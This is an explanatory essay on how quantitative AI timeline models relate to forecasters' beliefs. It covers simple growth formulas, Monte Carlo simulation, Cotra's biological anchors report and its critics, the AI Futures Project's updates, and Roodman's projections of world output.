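# How quantitative timeline models relate to the beliefs of AI forecasters

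## What a timeline model is and how it can relate to a belief

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Some forecasters use the point when an AI could replace a company's programmers, or when an AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental work (one common meaning of artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Others use transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

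A timeline model is an explicit calculation that turns stated inputs into a date, or into a probability distribution over dates. Many forecasters publish one beside their dates. Sometimes the model produced the date. In other cases the forecaster already held the date and used the model to check it, or to express a judgement in numbers. Readers tend to assume that the date came from the model. Whether it did became a prominent question in 2025 through a dispute over AI 2027, a scenario of superhuman AI arriving in 2027 that was published with a timeline model.

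### Dates as probabilities

Forecasters usually spread probability over many years, then summarise the spread with one or two numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 12% in 2030, with the other 43% spread thinly over later years. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median is the point with half the probability before it. The total reaches 45% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. A newspaper could report either year as "the prediction", and both would summarise the same belief.

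*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, names The Guardian, The Independent and other outlets that compared the group's old modal year with the output of a newer model run at median inputs. The difference between those two figures reflects both a change in the group's views and a change in the statistic used. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group's forecasts with Eli Lifland, already had a median of 2028 when the scenario came out.

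The median usually falls later than the mode because these distributions have a long tail on the late side. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed published timelines and summarised each by the dates at which its probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. For the prediction site Metaculus, as of October 2022, these dates were 2025, 2039 and 2193, so the 90% date is 154 years after the median, while the 10% date is only 14 years before it. Epoch filled gaps in its sources by fitting a curve, so the latest dates are approximate, but the skew is typical.

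### A one-line model

The simplest timeline model needs two inputs. One is the required growth: how many times larger some quantity, such as the computation used to train an AI, must become before the milestone arrives. The other is the factor by which that quantity grows each year. Then

years to wait = log(required growth) / log(yearly growth factor)

A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year grows by a factor of *g*^*t* in *t* years. It closes an *R*-fold gap when *g*^*t* = *R*, and taking logarithms gives *t* = log *R* / log *g*. A 1,000-fold gap takes 6.3 years to close at 3x growth a year, and 3 years at 10x.

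The forecast date is more sensitive to the pace than to the size of the gap. If the gap is really 10,000-fold rather than 1,000-fold, the wait at 3x a year lengthens by only 2.1 years. Doubling the pace (to 9x a year, since two years' growth now fits into one) brings the date forward by 3.1 years, while halving it pushes the date back by 6.3 years. This asymmetry is one source of the long tail of late dates. Another, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, is that growth in computing power and in the human workforce slows over time, so the same uncertainty about the gap covers more calendar years.

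Forecasters do use calculations this short. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took the length of task that AI systems complete with 80% reliability, assumed that it doubles every 170 days, and calculated that it would reach one month of human work in about four years, after between eight and nine doublings. The author said he was not very confident in extrapolating so far, because growth in computing power would probably slow towards the end of the period while progress on long tasks might speed up.

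The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out what growth rate a forecast implies. Someone who expects the milestone in three years and accepts that the gap is 1,000-fold must also accept growth of 10x a year. If measured growth is 3x a year, three years of it would close a gap of only 27-fold. The forecaster can then argue that the gap is far smaller than 1,000-fold, find a reason to expect growth to rise to 10x a year, or move the date. The arithmetic shows what keeping the three-year forecast requires, but it doesn't settle which of these responses is right.

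### Three relations between a model and a belief

A model *generates* a belief when a forecaster bases the belief on the model's output. For example, an analyst measures growth at 3x a year, estimates that a milestone is a 1,000-fold increase away, and so comes to expect it in about 6.3 years. If better data raise the growth figure to 4x, the model's output falls to five years and so does her expectation.

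A forecaster who already holds a belief may use a model to *test* it, by working out what the belief requires and asking whether that is plausible. If the belief fails this consistency check, the forecaster learns that it requires growth nobody has observed. Passing is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many different forecasts can pass. If the gap is 1,000-fold and any growth rate between 2x and 10x a year is plausible, every forecast from three to ten years passes, so the check gives no reason to prefer three.

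A model can also *express* a belief. Suppose a forecaster who has followed the field for years senses that the milestone is about three years off, and picks a gap and a growth factor that each seem right. The output lands near three years because the same judgement produced both the inputs and the date. Writing out the model is still useful because it lets a critic say "your gap is too small" instead of merely "I disagree". But counting the date and the calculation as two pieces of evidence would be a mistake, and the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the output is if the belief is true than if it is false) may be close to 1.

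In practice these relations mix, and a model and a belief can each influence the other. A forecaster who writes out her belief as a model may find that the inputs imply a date she did not expect, and change her mind. The model then becomes a source of her belief as well as an expression of it. She may instead decide that one of the inputs was wrong. Kokotajlo described such a mixture when his AGI median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. In a statement that the AI Futures Project reproduces, he mainly credited an argument that Lifland and a co-author had been developing into a model, but added that he was probably convinced because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown". By his account, the argument changed his stated date, and earlier events had made him more willing to accept it.

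### What goes into a model

How much a model can add to its author's judgement depends on where its inputs come from. Some inputs are measured, such as benchmark scores, company spending and survey results. Others are numbers the author estimates by judgement because no data determine them. Every model also involves choices about its structure, such as whether growth stays steady or speeds up.

In August 2026, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when the automated coder would arrive. A leading AI company with an automated coder would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their preferred quantity was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs, as the AI Futures Project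 lists them, were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

The five-month doubling time is based on surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic, who reported uplift of 1.25x and then, seven months later, 4x. This implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to about 3.5 months because the AI system in the later survey was above Anthropic's usual trend, and then to five, partly because colleagues thought progress was slower. The formula gives 8.5 months to the automated coder with the raw survey figure, 15 with the first correction and 21 with both. Each adjustment has a sensible reason (the surveys also report different kinds of average, and employees may overrate their tools), but together they account for more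 than half of the final wait. The present uplift of 2x is also a judgement between widely differing estimates. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low, while the later Anthropic survey gave 4x.

A measured input can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, it puts the real task length at about 16 minutes in OpenAI and nine in Google, and the extrapolated figures are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap of that size would delay a forecast date by only about five doublings of task length. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would matter more because the measured growth rate would then be wrong for forecasting too. His OpenAI figure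 is itself adjusted for tasks that researchers had posed ambiguously or that no one could solve.

Choices about a model's form are easy to overlook because they do not appear in a list of its numbers. At 3x a year, for example, each doubling takes 7.6 months, and closing the 1,000-fold gap takes 6.3 years. If growth starts at the same pace but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a pattern called superexponential growth, closing the gap takes 4.1 years. Data on past growth are often not enough to distinguish the two patterns.

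### Monte Carlo simulation

Since most inputs are uncertain, modellers commonly give each one a range instead of a single value. In a method called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from every range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting dates form the model's probability distribution.

The median of a model's simulated dates can differ from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. Suppose a milestone requires two stages in succession, and each is equally likely to take one, two or ten years. The median stage takes two years, so the median inputs give a total of four years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations include at least one ten-year stage, so the median total is eleven years. The AI Futures Project reports both statistics for its own models because the difference is sometimes large.

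Repeating the draws adds no evidence, because each repetition only applies the author's formula to values from the author's ranges. The width of the result therefore reflects the width of those ranges. Epoch AI describes a model of this type for whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. The model draws separate dates for sufficient hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience, and takes the latest as the arrival date. Its author combined historical data with his own prior estimates, and Epoch found the result very sensitive to some of these subjective estimates. The model also draws the four dates independently, although fast progress in scanning would probably speed up neuroscience too.

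### From the output to the forecaster's view

Few forecasters adopt their model's output unchanged. Their all-things-considered view is the forecast they hold after weighing that output with everything else they know, including the chance that the model is wrong. For Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August 2026 forecast, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to the AI Futures Project, he lowered these figures to 60% and 80% because they felt too confident to him. His reasons included unknowns and possible bottlenecks missing from the model. Epoch AI bases its review on this distinction, treating the outputs of explicit models as material for a starting estimate and forecasts made by judgement as closer to a final one.

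Because a model's output can differ from its author's belief, outsiders can look at whether the belief changes when the output does, or whether the author keeps the belief and changes the model to fit. Lifland's record, which the AI Futures Project sets out year by year, has several entries in which his belief moved with the model. His AGI median fell from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of a model gave shorter timelines than he expected, and it rose from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the published model. Such histories can be incomplete, though. Lifland writes that he has forgotten exactly why he moved to 2038, a change reported in January 2024.

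An author can also fit a model to a belief without leaving any trace, by privately trying inputs until the date looks right. So it matters whether the inputs were fixed before anyone saw the result. In August 2026 Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to three different methods without working out the answers, and took some confidence from how nearly the three dates agreed. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that subconscious bias towards existing views is possible, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo's procedure is better, though three sets of guesses from one person are hardly independent.

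Forecasters sometimes change a model because of new evidence, not only to protect a belief. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Even their most aggressive model distribution had given this outcome a probability of less than 4%. They moved their forecasts sharply earlier and named the METR report as the biggest reason. They also discarded the simulated runs that did not match the new estimate and looked for the model's mistake. The outside evidence changed both their beliefs and their model, and the old output was useful mainly for showing how surprising that evidence was.

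## The biological anchors report

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a draft report released in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Like the one-line model, it has two parts, a gap and the pace at which the world closes it. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020, using quantities from biology as guides. She then projected when a developer could afford that much. The model's median date fell in the early 2050s, and Cotra rounded it to 2050.

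### From the brain to the cost of training

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra asked when some project could afford to train a single model that would amount to transformative AI once it was copied and put to work everywhere. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

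Nobody has trained such a model, so there are no data on how much computation the training would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and started from its computing power, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. The central figure of 10^15 comes from multiplying about 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons) by roughly one signal per second and one FLOP per signal. The synapse count and firing rate come from neuroscience, but the number of FLOP per signal is a judgement.

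Cotra then assumed that the AI would need ten times the brain's computing power, or 10^16 FLOP per second. In an interview about the report, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she explained that this factor combined two guesses. Human designs tend to be about a hundred times worse than evolved ones, as cameras are worse than eyes, but a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which cut the requirement by a factor of ten.

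Training a model takes far more computation than running it. The blogger Scott Alexander follows the conversion from one to the other in a long summary of the report, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). At about 10 FLOP per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), the model would have about 10^15 parameters, against GPT-3's 10^11. Researchers had measured how the data needed for training grow with the number of parameters. Extrapolating that trend gave

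training computation = 10^30 FLOP × effective horizon length in seconds

The effective horizon length is how long a model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a system learning the video game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute match. A person working on a hard mathematics problem might spend an hour before checking the answer. Cotra could not measure the horizon that a transformative model would need, so she used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The logarithmic midpoint of the shortest range is 32 seconds, which gives an estimate of about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Moving to the next longer range multiplies the estimate by 1,000 each time.

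These three cases are the neural network anchors. Cotra added three others that use biology differently. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a child grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for about 10^9 seconds, this comes to 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what was used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this far too low because existing AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. Her adjusted median was about 10^28 FLOP.

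The evolution anchor estimates the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with about 10^20 alive at any moment. If each performs 10^5 FLOP per second, roughly the figure for a nematode worm, the total is 10^41 FLOP. The genome anchor assumes a long horizon and a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes that could grow into brains, a much smaller space than all possible brains.

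Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists the medians and the probability that Cotra gave to each anchor:

| Anchor | Guide to the computation needed | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
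| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are too low | – | 10% |

Alexander gives the weights the other way round, with 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long. With either set of weights, the anchors span 13 orders of magnitude before Cotra adds uncertainty around each one.

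### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra told Filan that assigning the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Most of her critics had also focused on the weights. Some thought the amount of compute in the lifetime anchor would be enough, while others thought an amount much below the evolution anchor would not be.

Cotra tried giving all the anchors equal weight and using only the three neural network anchors. The median hardly moved either way, and she said a large difference would have made her nervous. But equal weights gave quite a different probability of transformative AI within five or ten years, and she said Open Philanthropy cared more about those early years than about the median.

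Her weights also drew on a belief about markets. She reasoned that if a transformative model had cost only a million dollars to train in 2020, somebody would almost certainly have trained one already. So she reduced the probability of very low costs, with smaller reductions as the cost rose towards $30 billion. She thought that if she had not reasoned this way, and had expected AI to improve suddenly, her forecast would have been at least five years earlier and perhaps ten. People who already expected AI within about five years complained that she was close to ruling out their view in advance, and she partly agreed.

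### When a developer could afford it

The second half of the model projects three quantities: the price of computation, the most a developer would spend on one training run, and the reduction in required computation from better algorithms. Cotra had more data for these inputs than for the anchors, but still adjusted each one by judgement.

| Input | Value in the report | What was measured | What Cotra judged |
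|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's computing power | 10^15 FLOP per second | Synapses and firing rates | FLOP per signal (Carlsmith's estimate) |
| Model's size relative to the brain | 10 times | Some natural and human designs | The factor itself |
| Training data | Grows with the number of parameters | Language models up to GPT-3's size | That the trend holds for far larger models |
| Horizon length | One second to 32 years | Nothing directly | The ranges |
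| Anchor weights | 5% to 30% | Nothing directly | All of them |
| Price of computation | 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020; price halves every 2.5 years | Past prices, lately halving every 3–4 years | A return to faster progress, and its limit |
| Spending on one training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years | Recent growth in spending | The later slowdown, and a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
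| Algorithmic progress | Computation needed halves every 2–3 years | A 44-fold gain in image recognition over 7 years | A slower rate for transformative AI, and its limits |

The last row had the weakest support. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months. Cotra used a slower rate because researchers had worked directly on this narrow task, whereas nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation a transformative model would need. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", she wrote in the report, adding that she had spent the least time on this component. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits to such progress.

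A rough calculation combines the two halves. At 2020 prices, the medium horizon anchor would have cost $3 × 10^17, more than 3,000 times the annual output of the world economy. If the price of computation and the amount needed each halve every 2.5 years, the total cost halves every 15 months. If spending also doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it matches the cost in about 2044, at several hundred billion dollars. By the same arithmetic, a developer could afford the lifetime anchor in about 2027 and the short horizon anchor in about 2037, but the long horizon anchor no earlier than the mid-2050s, because spending would reach its limit before matching the cost.

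Cotra's own calculation used a full range of values for each anchor and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation, so the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She used a single projected value for the pace in each year. The resulting probability of transformative AI was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

### What Cotra and Open Philanthropy believed

In 2016, before the report was written, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra told Filan that the foundation suspected this was right and was already making grants on that basis. It wanted to know whether there was a good case for AI arriving within 10 to 20 years. She said that if she had found no plausible route within 30 years, the foundation would have talked much less about AI and put more into slow,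 broad work such as education.

The model let the foundation check an existing belief, and its results were consistent with that belief. It wasn't a severe test, because the anchors ranged from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP and a modest weight on the low end was enough to produce a 10% chance by 2036. Cotra also chose the weights knowing what her employer suspected. The model did provide an account of how AI could arrive that early and what it would cost, which the 2016 claim had lacked.

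Cotra's personal forecast followed the model more closely. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave the report's results as about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She wrote that these had been roughly her all-things-considered view in 2020, because other ways of thinking about the question gave her little reason to change them. She also wrote that her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot", and that she would have given different numbers on different days. In 2021 she told Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, to allow for the chance that the model was wrong.

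Karnofsky called the biological anchors method the biggest input to his thinking about timelines, apart from his trust in other people's views. But his median was about 2060, roughly ten years later than Cotra's. He said he made his estimates more conservative because a claim as large as transformative AI carries a burden of proof.

### The 2022 update

By the time of her update, Cotra's median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her odds for 2036 had risen from 15:85 to 35:65. She calculated that this change implied everything she had learned or thought of since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not.

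She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a change in how she pictured the milestone. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost any task a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI systems could soon build others that would automate the rest of science. This reason was an argument about what counts as transformative, not a response to a measurement.

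The first change of judgement led to a second. Cotra had given weight to long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and that training it to do so would need long episodes. She had seen little evidence that the compute needed for such training was falling, but she came to think that the first transformative models might not need this ability, since a system that writes code can get feedback quickly. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model like GPT-3, scaled up to about the size of a brain, would be enough. This would take less compute because its horizon would be around one second, whereas her original short horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds.

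The model's structure was also flawed. Cotra had projected hardware, spending and algorithms as fixed trends, which ignored the chance that profitable AI would attract more investment and that AI systems would speed up research. Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, was building a model that included these effects.

New evidence appeared only lower down Cotra's list. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, which modestly raised her confidence in a premise she had already thought 80% likely. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, though she was unsure how much this should change her view. Last, she corrected a single number, because computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed. In the rough calculation above, a tenfold error in the price changes the date by about two and a half years, or four once spending has reached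 its limit. So most of the ten-year change had other causes, mainly her judgement about what a transformative model would have to do.

Another new finding pushed the date later, which shows how much the forecast depends on the model's form. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a network with *N* parameters grow in proportion to *N*^0.8. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the most efficient amount of data grows in proportion to *N* itself. Cotra's method sets the network's size by comparison with a brain, so more data per parameter meant more computation and a later date. Readers objected that the old way of training still worked, so discovering a more efficient one could only make AI cheaper. Cotra's inference is valid if AI needs a network of a certain size, and the readers' is valid if it needs a certain level of performance.

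Cotra also named social pressures on her judgement. She was reluctant to revise her estimate by much because doing so might make her earlier view look unreasonable. In the other direction, most of the people around her expected AI soon, and she had heard two years of criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early. These pressures limit how much independent evidence her revision adds to what her colleagues already believed, though they don't make her new median wrong.

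In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested that it doubled every year. Her list did not address this.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Other critics thought that better inputs could not fix the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through an invented dialogue between himself, Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. He was among the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, and he expected it sooner than Cotra did. He argued that the amount of computation a brain performs is no better a guide to when AI will arrive than the roughly 20 watts it runs on, because brains and chips use both energy and computation so differently. Nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will be able to draw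 20 watts.

In his account, the arrival date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed reliably. Since knowledge accumulates, he expected any cost estimate based on today's methods to be too high. Researchers would look for cheaper methods rather than wait until 2050 to afford the expensive one.

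Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected that, at this rate, algorithms would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. A developer using the techniques of 2006 and 50 times the computing power should then be able to match the best AI of 2021, which he thought absurd.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, responded with evidence from computer chess that Alexander reproduces. With modern algorithms, a programmer could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner did. Modern hardware would have provided a more than 1,000-fold gain, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But Christiano added that the result reverses for the playing strength of 2015, because the old algorithms could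 hardly reach it with any amount of computation. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison, and Cotra's source had chosen an old one.

Karnofsky defended the model by arguing that Yudkowsky had misread its purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but valued it for setting a soft upper limit on when AI would arrive. Training one enormous model is a wasteful way to build AI, so if developers could afford to do it by a certain date, they would probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then. The report itself allowed for AI arriving by a quite different path. Cotra had still used the result as a central estimate, because safety testing, regulation or a lack of data might cause delays that the model left out.

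A soft upper limit holds only if the wasteful method eventually works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and expected a scaled-up GPT-3 to stop improving at about the level one would expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that methods close to existing ones would probably work after decades of further innovation. Events have so far favoured Karnofsky, since AI systems have improved well past that level while still using neural networks and large-scale training. Yudkowsky was closer to right about the direction of the report's error. He had expected AI before 2050, either because current methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find better ones, and most forecasters now agree with him about the date.

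### The thirty-year pattern

Yudkowsky's second criticism was about where the 2050 median came from. He cited a half-serious law, which he credited to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put powerful AI about 30 years away. The report, written in 2020, fitted this law exactly. Yudkowsky suggested that a model with enough "tunable underdetermined parameters" would give whatever date seemed reasonable to its author. If so, the model's output only reflected a belief that Cotra already held.

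Karnofsky disputed the pattern. Matthew Barnett, a researcher, tested it on a collection of past forecasts and found that a line fitted to all of them did not match it. When he left out forecasts for dates after 2100, the match improved and the typical forecast was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky also argued that "a few decades" had been a sensible answer for the past few decades, so there was nothing wrong with giving it again. The method also did not require a forecast of 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used the report to reach medians of 15 years or less.

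The calculation does not lead everyone to the same date. Careful readers can get anything from 15 to 40 years out of the same framework, depending largely on which inputs they find plausible. This dependence on inputs was Yudkowsky's complaint. Karnofsky conceded that people who expected AI soon for unrelated reasons would find no positive argument in the report to change their minds. He thought it was more useful to people who assumed that transformative AI was far off.

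### A complicated model with a simple core

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism, arguing that the report's six anchors and hundreds of pages mostly restated one assumption, that computing power would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. If that continues for enough decades, a developer can afford even as much computation as evolution used. He added, almost in passing, that the model also relied on a forecast of algorithmic progress drawn from a single paper about image recognition.

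Alexander returned to these arguments in 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law, because readers can still learn something new about the date from a calculation that rests on a background assumption. But he accepted the general point that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. The aside about algorithms turned out to be more important than the other arguments.

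Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had found a related fault. He thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had given the computation required a very wide range but treated the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms as fixed. Under the one-line formula, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at 3.6x a year. If growth could be anywhere from 2.5x to 10x a year, the wait ranges from 12 to 30 years, even if the size of the gap is known. Hobbhahn also predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

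Cotra had published a spreadsheet so that readers could try other inputs, but the early experiments did not expose the problem. When she and Filan changed inputs during their interview, they removed algorithmic progress altogether, which lowered the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 20% to 12%, but they did not try speeding it up. In 2022 Alexander did use a faster rate for algorithms, and his median moved from 2052 to about 2065. But he also changed the anchor weights, slowed the fall in hardware prices and cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, so his result does not isolate the effect of faster algorithms.

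### Growth since 2020

The projected pace can now be checked against five years of data. The figures in Alexander's retrospective come from John Crox, who in 2025 compared the inputs of Davidson's later model with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute (the computation used in training, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would grow about 3.6x a year, but it grew about 10.7x. Raw computation alone grew 3.6x a year, the rate Cotra had expected for computation and algorithms combined.

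Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about 12 orders of magnitude, which would take a developer from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35. The formula then gives

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

Most of the difference comes from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve 1.3x a year but which improved 3.0x a year. Correcting only that input gives total growth of 8.3x a year and reduces the wait to 13.1 years. Correcting only the growth in raw computation gives total growth of 4.7x a year and a wait of 17.9 years.

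These constant rates simplify the report. Cotra projected that spending would grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, and that spending, hardware and algorithms would all eventually level off. A constant 3.6x from 2020 therefore closes the gap in about 2042, ten years before her model's median. A constant 10.7x is also unrealistic over the long run, since spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy forever.

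Cotra's decision to slow the measured rate explains only part of the error. Without that adjustment, the image-recognition data imply an improvement of about 1.7x a year, so about two-thirds of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, was already in the measurement. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a system from 2012 was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while many remained for the most advanced AI. Christiano's chess comparison had suggested the same effect.

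The anchors turned out to be less of a problem than their critics had expected. Alexander reports that the high and low anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He also says that the choice of horizon hardly matters compared with a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. That seems too strong, because the short and long horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, which is equivalent to nine years of growth at 3.6x a year, or about five years at 10.7x.

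Transformative AI has not arrived, so no one has yet checked the anchors against its actual date. Alexander judges the 2050 median mistaken by comparing it with what forecasters expect now. Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030, and Alexander counts the match with current expectations as evidence for the method. But many of today's forecasters learned to think about timelines partly from Cotra's report, so their agreement with a corrected version of it is not fully independent evidence that either is right.

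## Economic growth projections

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. A forecaster who accepts that definition can project economic output directly, without modeling brains or chips. Her Open Philanthropy colleagues David Roodman and Tom Davidson studied such projections in 2020 and 2021, respectively. The AI Futures Project has since extrapolated AI companies' revenue in a similar way.

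### Twelve thousand years of output

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) studies gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars and ends at $73.6 trillion. The starting value is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so the early figures are mainly estimates of population. They are also sparse, with 5,000 years between the first two.

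World output has grown superexponentially. Its early doublings took thousands of years, and the latest, from 2000 to 2019, took 19. Roodman found that a power law, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, fitted the series far better than an exponential.

He traced this acceleration to technology. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same ideas as the first. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it triples every input, and output rises ninefold to 36. The generation after that would multiply output by 49.

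### Why the curve reaches infinity

Without the random shocks that Roodman later added, a power law of this kind makes the growth rate *g* depend on output *Y*:

*g* = *cY*^*B*, which means d*Y*/d*t* = *cY*^(1+*B*)

The modeller fits the constants *c* and *B* to the data. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, the solution is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *B* *g*₀ *t*)^(1/*B*)

where *Y*₀ and *g*₀ are output and the growth rate at the start. The denominator reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, after 1/(*B* *g*₀) years.

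Output can grow without bound in a finite time because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If *B* is 0.5, that fraction is 71%, so when the first doubling takes 20 years, the infinitely many that follow take another 48 years in total. The same is true in kind for any *B* above zero, so once the data show the growth rate rising on average, the form of the equation guarantees an explosion, and the exact figures affect only its date.

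The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues pointed out this implication in 1960. They fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

Roodman hoped that randomness would make an explosion to infinite output possible but not inevitable. He built a model in which plagues, wars and lucky inventions push output off its path, fitted it to the gross world product (GWP) series, and simulated thousands of futures. The median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95% confidence range for the median of 16 years either side, and the chance of no explosion was 1 in 10^69. All these figures depend on the equation having the correct form. When he started the model in 10,000 BCE instead of 2019, the median year of explosion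 was 1527.

### What Roodman made of the date

Roodman called his model the best statistical representation of world economic history that he had seen, but suggested that this distinction was worth little. He took the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that the equation stops applying before that point. For instance, new ideas take time to spread, and a simulation that advances one generation at a time produces enormous but finite output. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the model projected collapse instead of explosive growth.

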